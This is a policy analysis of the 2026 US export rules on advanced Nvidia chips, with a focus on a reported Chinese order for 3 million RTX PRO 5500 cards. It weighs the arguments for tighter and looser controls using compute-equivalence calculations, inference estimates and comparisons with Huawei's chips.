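The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers only after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must apply for the license. The bureau reviews applications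 case by case.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or fewer than 240 B300s, a small data center by current standards. BIS combines the TPP of sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large system among several buildings.

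The rule applies to the advanced chips and computers that already required a license for China, along with related software and technology. It does not lower the total processing performance (TPP) thresholds.

**From when.** The main dates are:

- November 19, 2026: The rule takes effect.
- January 19, 2027: The comment period ends.
- February 17, 2027: The 90-day deadline expires for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit. Those that want to continue must have a license by then or "face future export restrictions".

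BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show someone. It said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception would not cover chatbots, but it could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba's shopping sites.

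A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had never enforced.

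### Does the rule affect cards shipped to China?

The remote-access rule does not appear to affect the October order. The companies want to import the cards, and the rule's main purpose is to control chips that stay outside China. It covers data centers "wherever located", which could include those in China, but it applies only to chips above the existing thresholds. Nvidia already needed a license to send those chips to China.

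The rule would probably not stop a Chinese company from renting RTX PRO 5500s in Malaysia, because the card is outside the categories that BIS restricted as long as it needs no license for China. If BIS reclassified the card as a data-center product, the rule would cover it too.

BIS's justification for the rule is harder to reconcile with its treatment of the card. The agency warned that Chinese companies could use rented computing power for "training or running" advanced models that would help with cyberattacks, weapons development and disinformation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly want the cards to run models. Their order of 3 million cards would have a total TPP almost 1,200 times the limit for a foreign data center.

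BIS might reply that the speed of each chip matters more than the combined speed, because 760 well-connected H200s can train a model together much more easily than thousands of cards with slow links. That argument is good for training but much weaker for inference.

Losing rented capacity abroad could make the cards more valuable to Chinese companies. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed their orders before BIS issued the rule. They may have expected it, but the rule itself can't have caused the rush.

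### Suspected diversion and the fight over Megaspeed

The administration also acted against companies it suspected of moving restricted chips into China. By November 29 the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). The Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China.

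BIS does not appear to have put ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent on its Entity List. Listing a buyer could block its share of the order without changing the TPP thresholds, but it would also cut one of China's largest technology companies off from many other American products.

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the center of the Huang affair, caused an open dispute within the cabinet. In the week before his CNBC interview, Bessent said he was frustrated by how long the Commerce Department had taken to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Treasury secretaries rarely criticize another department's export enforcement in public, and Bessent's remarks put Lutnick under heavy pressure. Public Citizen's *TIMELINE* also accused Lutnick's department of mishandling the suspected smuggling.

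The dispute seems to have reached the remote-access rule. In its press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally credit other departments with writing their rules. The release also does not quote Lutnick or Kessler. Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule it disliked, or the Treasury may have insisted on the credit.

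Either way, Bessent had gained influence over a policy that Commerce normally controls, so his remark about "the proper chip restrictions" matters more. He wanted limits on remote access and faster action against Megaspeed, but he did not call for lower performance thresholds. This suggests that his growing role did not make a new restriction on the RTX PRO 5500 more likely.

The new rule would also make a repeat of the Megaspeed case harder. Nvidia now needs a license to send advanced chips to a Singaporean company, even if Nvidia knows nothing about that company's customers. Before the rule, much depended on whether officials had already identified the buyer as a risk.

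### Lutnick agrees to testify

In December, questions turned to what Lutnick's department had known and approved. CNA's *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee* (2026) reported that Lutnick would appear, after a senior Republican had criticized his apparent refusal. The Senate Banking Committee also authorized a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

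At the December 3 hearing, Huang told senators that Trump had called twice during the days he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Those contacts show that the White House involved itself closely in Nvidia's leadership, but nothing indicates that the calls dealt with the Chinese order.

The administration could still restrict the card quickly. BIS does not have to give notice or take comments before it changes an export rule, and both the January and November rules took effect on the day of publication. BIS could also send Nvidia a private letter, as it probably did with the H20. Commercial deliveries are months away, so officials have time to act before most of the cards leave the factory. Senators could use Lutnick's testimony to ask publicly whether the card needs a license and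 whether BIS intends to change that.

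## The arguments for tighter and looser rules

Almost nobody has argued in public about the RTX PRO 5500 by name. The arguments for tighter and looser rules come from earlier disputes over the H20 and H200, and they only partly apply to this card.

The strongest argument for tighter rules is that the thresholds limit how fast each card can be but not how many cards a Chinese company can buy. People who would leave the rules alone can answer that Nvidia will deliver too few cards to matter much, and that a ban would push Chinese developers toward Huawei. The order gives little support for loosening the rules, because Nvidia could not make more of the cards even if Washington dropped its limits now.

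### Is China short of computing power?

The case for tighter rules depends on Chinese companies being short of computing power. If they could get all they wanted, withholding one card would achieve nothing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 post published by the company that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. He wrote that Chinese factories can produce only a limited number of chips, so Chinese companies can't build stronger models than American ones without American hardware. Amodei was responding to an open letter in which technology companies defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mainly covered his position on those models.

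There is good evidence of a shortage. In September 2025, four people told Reuters (2025) that Huawei and its rival Cambricon could not supply enough chips, which kept demand for Nvidia's strong. Judging by prices, the shortage seems to have worsened since. Kwon (2026) reports that the RTX 6000D, which few Chinese companies wanted in 2025, has doubled in price in China since Nvidia stopped making it. It would now cost around $14,000, while an RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well and costs $11,400. By November a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing.

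Smaller companies want the new card too. On October 13, a week before the Reuters story, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of them, Kwon writes. At $11,400 each, they would cost $228 million. The company warned that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or shrink the delivery. A stock exchange filing is firmer evidence than an anonymous source, although both describe purchases rather than deliveries.

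Opponents of new restrictions can reply that chips are scarce everywhere. Customers outside China are also paying more to rent Nvidia hardware, so high Chinese prices don't prove that the controls are responsible. That point is fair, but the card is no less useful to China, because a company that loses access to one supplier during a worldwide shortage will struggle to find another.

### Does inference matter enough to restrict?

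Amodei's argument depends on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. That argument is about training, but the buyers reportedly want these cards mainly for inference. He also wrote seven weeks before Nvidia unveiled the RTX PRO 5500 and did not define "powerful chips". His post therefore supports restricting this card less strongly than it supports restricting the H200. In January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted his comparison of H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

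But some of what Amodei fears would happen after training. He described a Chinese developer secretly training a model, then giving it to the army for drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance. Drones would probably run small models on board, but reading the messages of hundreds of millions of people every day would take an enormous amount of inference, which slow links between cards would barely slow down.

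Inference also helps developers build better models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on what worked. Producing those attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing time. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument in 2025 about the H20. Companies that serve more customers also earn more to spend on the next model.

The obvious objection to a ban on military grounds is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run chatbots, shops and video apps. If the Chinese government wanted chips for its army, it could take them from companies that already have them, and it would need far fewer than 3 million. A ban would therefore hurt consumer services before it hurt the military. This objection seems right for most military uses, though less so for mass surveillance. The commercial argument for a ban is stronger, but Washington would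 have to go further and restrict a card because it would help Chinese AI companies compete, even if the Chinese military never used it.

Anthropic would gain from that, since it competes with those companies. Amodei acknowledged in his post that banning Chinese open models would shield American developers from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Limits on chips would handicap the same competitors. His interest is a reason to check his premises against other evidence, which supports them at least on the shortage.

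### How many H200s is the order worth?

The simplest way to measure the order is to convert it into H200s by total processing performance (TPP):

H200 equivalents = N × (TPP of the card ÷ TPP of the H200)

N is the number of cards. Nvidia has not published the card's TPP, so the calculation below uses 4,750, just under the limit for workstation cards. The H200's is about 15,800. For the whole order:

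3,000,000 × (4,750 ÷ 15,800) ≈ 900,000

The table repeats this for the 5% to 10% that Nvidia reportedly expects to deliver. It also converts the cards by memory bandwidth and memory capacity, which matter more for inference.

| Share delivered | Cards | H200s with the same total TPP | H200s with the same total memory bandwidth | H200s with the same total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000,000 | 900,000 | 870,000 | 1,790,000 |
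| 10% | 300,000 | 90,000 | 87,000 | 179,000 |
| 5% | 150,000 | 45,000 | 44,000 | 89,000 |

The result far overstates the cards' usefulness for training. Matching one H200 takes more than three cards, so a training job has to be divided among three times as many processors, which exchange data over links about a seventh as fast. Each card also reads its memory more slowly. At full power, 3.3 cards draw about 2,000 watts, compared with 700 for one H200. A company could still use the cards to adapt existing models or to train small ones.

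Even 45,000 to 90,000 H200 equivalents would provide useful computing power. A January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If most were H100s, which compute as fast as H200s, a tenth of the October order would be comparable to a year of smuggling, which Washington treats as a serious problem at that scale.

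A tenth of the order, or 300,000 cards, has the same total TPP as fewer than 30,000 B300s, and the largest American AI data centers hold several times that many. Someone worried about China overtaking the United States should therefore be fairly relaxed about 300,000 cards, though all 3 million would be harder to dismiss.

### Should the rules limit quantity?

BIS already caps H200 exports at a share of American shipments and adds up the chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. It has no similar total for cards below the thresholds, presumably because it set those thresholds with gamers and design studios that buy one or two cards in mind.

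The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick complained that the H200 had six times the processing power of the chips the rules allowed. They were probably comparing it with the H20. The rules set a higher limit for workstation cards, and the H200 has about 3.3 times the processing power of a card just under that limit, so the gap narrows with no change in the rules.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that America's lead will last only if US and allied policy preserves it, and that export policy has drifted. He says the administration's stated position is still that America's most advanced chips, "including Blackwells", should not go to China. Because "Blackwell" also covers gaming cards, that position is too vague to establish whether selling the RTX PRO 5500 to China would violate it.

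Enforcement is the main difficulty with a limit on quantity. If a card needs no license, BIS doesn't know who is buying it. It would have to make exporters report large shipments or apply for a license once a customer passed some number, say 10,000 cards a year. That wouldn't affect ordinary users, but a determined buyer could stay under the limit by ordering through subsidiaries and resellers. The limit could still catch very large orders, because an order for a million cards would be hard to hide and Nvidia would have a lot to lose by helping.

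A lower TPP threshold would be simpler to enforce, but it would also cover gaming cards. Judging by its past responses, Nvidia would have a slower model on sale within months.

### What could a server with eight cards do?

Inference operators often put eight cards in one server and spread a model across them. Eight RTX PRO 5500s together have 672 gigabytes of memory and would cost about $91,000, not including the rest of the server.

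A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, or weights. At 8 bits each, they would fill 671 gigabytes and leave almost no room for users' conversations. At 4 bits, they take up about 336 gigabytes and leave half the memory free. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't, so the card is better suited to running such models than its age and price might suggest.

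The slow links between the cards add fairly little delay. If the operator splits every layer of the model across all eight cards, each card has to send the others about 3 megabytes for each fragment of text. When the server is writing replies to 100 people at once, that adds up to 300 megabytes per step, which takes about 5 milliseconds over the card's connection. Reading the weights from memory already takes about 30 milliseconds per step. In theory, each user would get more than 20 fragments a second, which is faster than most people read.

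Long prompts are harder to process. For a document of 10,000 fragments, each card would have to send about 30 gigabytes of data, which takes half a second, while the arithmetic takes perhaps a third of that. An eight-chip H200 server could move the same data in less than a tenth of a second. AI agents would be affected most because they read long documents and program code all day. Engineers can reduce the traffic by giving each card its own group of layers, but then a single reply takes longer.

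Links between cards hardly matter for smaller models. ServerNews notes that the operator can divide one card into two independent processors with 42 gigabytes of memory each, enough for a model that answers routine customer questions.

At 100 users per server, the full order could serve about 37 million people at once, and a tenth of it nearly 4 million. Although real servers would serve fewer, these figures explain why a company with a popular chatbot would want the cards. The cards are weak at training models, but that would not reassure anyone who objects to Chinese companies running AI services on American hardware at this scale.

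### Nvidia's case against the controls

Stan reported that Nvidia called the US controls "outdated" when the order became public. Huang's fuller argument is about the market Nvidia lost. Brussels Report quotes him as saying in October 2025, "We went from 95% market share to 0%." He said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea.

Beijing caused some of that loss. In August 2025, according to the same article, publicly owned computing centers in China were told to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. Beijing has also obstructed purchases of the RTX 6000D, the H200 and a gaming card, all of which Washington allowed. Looser US rules therefore would not guarantee Nvidia more sales in China.

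Lost revenue is a poor reason to loosen the rules now. Analysts put potential H200 sales in China at more than $14 billion a year, Asia Times reported in May. That is about 3% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and the company already has more orders than it can fill. The argument would be much stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

Nvidia's best argument is that as long as Chinese developers use CUDA, its software for using its chips, the company keeps its customers and Washington retains some leverage over them. Most AI developers write programs that depend on CUDA, and moving those programs to another company's hardware takes time and introduces errors. Wccftech attributes Chinese buyers' preference for Nvidia largely to CUDA and to NVLink, the fast connection between its data-center chips. The RTX PRO 5500 doesn't have NVLink, so CUDA probably matters more in this order.

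At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei questioned whether selling American hardware abroad gives the United States much influence, according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026). His doubt seems reasonable. Leverage works only if Washington is willing to cut off supply, and each cutoff has given Chinese companies more reason to prepare for the next. CUDA is very valuable to Nvidia, but not necessarily to the US government.

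The software argument also supports the present rules better than it supports loosening them, because the rules already let Nvidia sell China a card that runs CUDA. Nvidia would need a different argument for being allowed to sell a faster one.

### Would a ban help Huawei?

If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei faces less competition. It can charge more, spend the money on better chips, and get developers used to its software. People who favor looser rules often say the controls have built up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back.

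The October order is a good test of this because the RTX PRO 5500's reported price is close to that of Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The table uses the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025, which the chips it ships may not match.

| | RTX PRO 5500 | Ascend 950PR, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 4,750 (assumed) | About 8,000 |
| Memory | 84 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
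| Links between chips | About 128 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

Huawei's chip is better on every listed specification, yet Chinese companies have tried to buy 6 million of Nvidia's cards. Either they can't get enough chips from Huawei, or they think Nvidia's work better in practice. The people who spoke to Reuters in 2025 cited a shortage of domestic chips, and three of them, who worked in engineering operations at Chinese technology firms, said Nvidia's performed better.

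The effect of a ban depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban won't increase its sales next year, and the would-be buyers of Nvidia cards will go without. If software is holding Huawei back, a ban would force developers to solve that problem, and they might never return to Nvidia.

Most evidence on output suggests that supply is the tighter limit for now. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At a TPP of roughly 12,000 each, those chips would together have about half the computing speed of the full October order, or five times the speed of a tenth of the order. Kwon writes that China's limited access to advanced chipmaking equipment makes it hard for the country to close the gap with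 American companies. The letter to Lutnick cites a projection that China won't produce a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028.

Even so, Chinese buyers are changing their habits. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The survey found that the effort to replace foreign AI chips was making progress and would probably benefit Huawei and Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker. Many of the companies were also evaluating Cambricon's products. The sample is small, and companies that evaluate a chip may not buy it. But Huawei will need ordinary business customers like these once it can make enough chips.

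It is hard to say how much of this the US controls caused. Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and it has restricted Nvidia's products even when Washington allowed them. The controls surely made Chinese companies more willing to try domestic chips. They also kept Chinese factories from getting the best chipmaking machines, which is why Huawei can't make enough chips.

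A ban on the RTX PRO 5500 would probably reduce China's computing power in 2027 and help Huawei somewhat in later years. That trade-off should appeal to someone who expects the next two or three years to decide which country leads in AI, but much less to someone who expects the contest to last decades.

### Do cards for China leave American buyers short?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act want American customers to get scarce chips first. They argue that if Nvidia has limited capacity at TSMC, each card it makes for ByteDance uses silicon that could have gone to an American company.

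American AI companies mostly want data-center chips. Canceling the Chinese order for RTX PRO 5500s would not produce more Rubins, which are made on different TSMC production lines. It might free some older capacity for B300s, if Nvidia could also get the advanced packaging and memory those chips need.

Gamers and professionals have a better complaint, because the card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 and so competes with it for supply. Tom's Hardware made this point in the headline *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. Each RTX PRO 5500 also uses as much memory as 2.6 RTX 5090s, so the memory in 300,000 of them would be enough for almost 800,000 gaming cards.

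American buyers of Nvidia's top workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, might lose less, because some of the silicon going to China may have too many defects for that card. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of the silicon is that defective.

Nvidia's defenders can add that large orders pay for new capacity. Over several years that is probably true, since memory makers and TSMC expand when they expect to sell more. Future capacity doesn't help an American who wants a card in early 2027, but that buyer is likely to be an engineering firm or a film studio, and its longer wait is hard to call a threat to national security.

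### How both sides use the same order

| What happened | As an argument for tightening | As an argument for keeping or loosening the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies ordered 3 million cards | The controls have left China short of computing power, and this card is a way around them | China is still a huge market, and American companies should be serving it |
| They wanted Nvidia's card at about the price of Huawei's chip | China can't easily replace American hardware, so restrictions work | Developers still prefer CUDA, and a ban would teach them to do without it |
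| Beijing signaled that it would allow purchases | Even Beijing accepts that domestic chips are not enough | Nvidia can win back customers that it seemed to have lost |
| Nvidia may deliver only 5% to 10% | Washington can act before most cards ship, and at little cost to Nvidia | Too few cards will arrive to justify a new rule |

Most of these readings are reasonable on their own, but some can't be combined because they assume different delivery volumes. A supporter of tighter rules who warns of 900,000 H200 equivalents is assuming full delivery, and can't also say that a ban would cost Nvidia almost nothing. Nvidia's defenders are also inconsistent if they count $35 billion in sales but dismiss the computing power as trivial. At full delivery, both the sales and the risk are large. If only a tenth of the order were delivered, Nvidia would earn about $3.4 billion and China would get the equivalent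 of 90,000 H200s, mostly for running chatbots.
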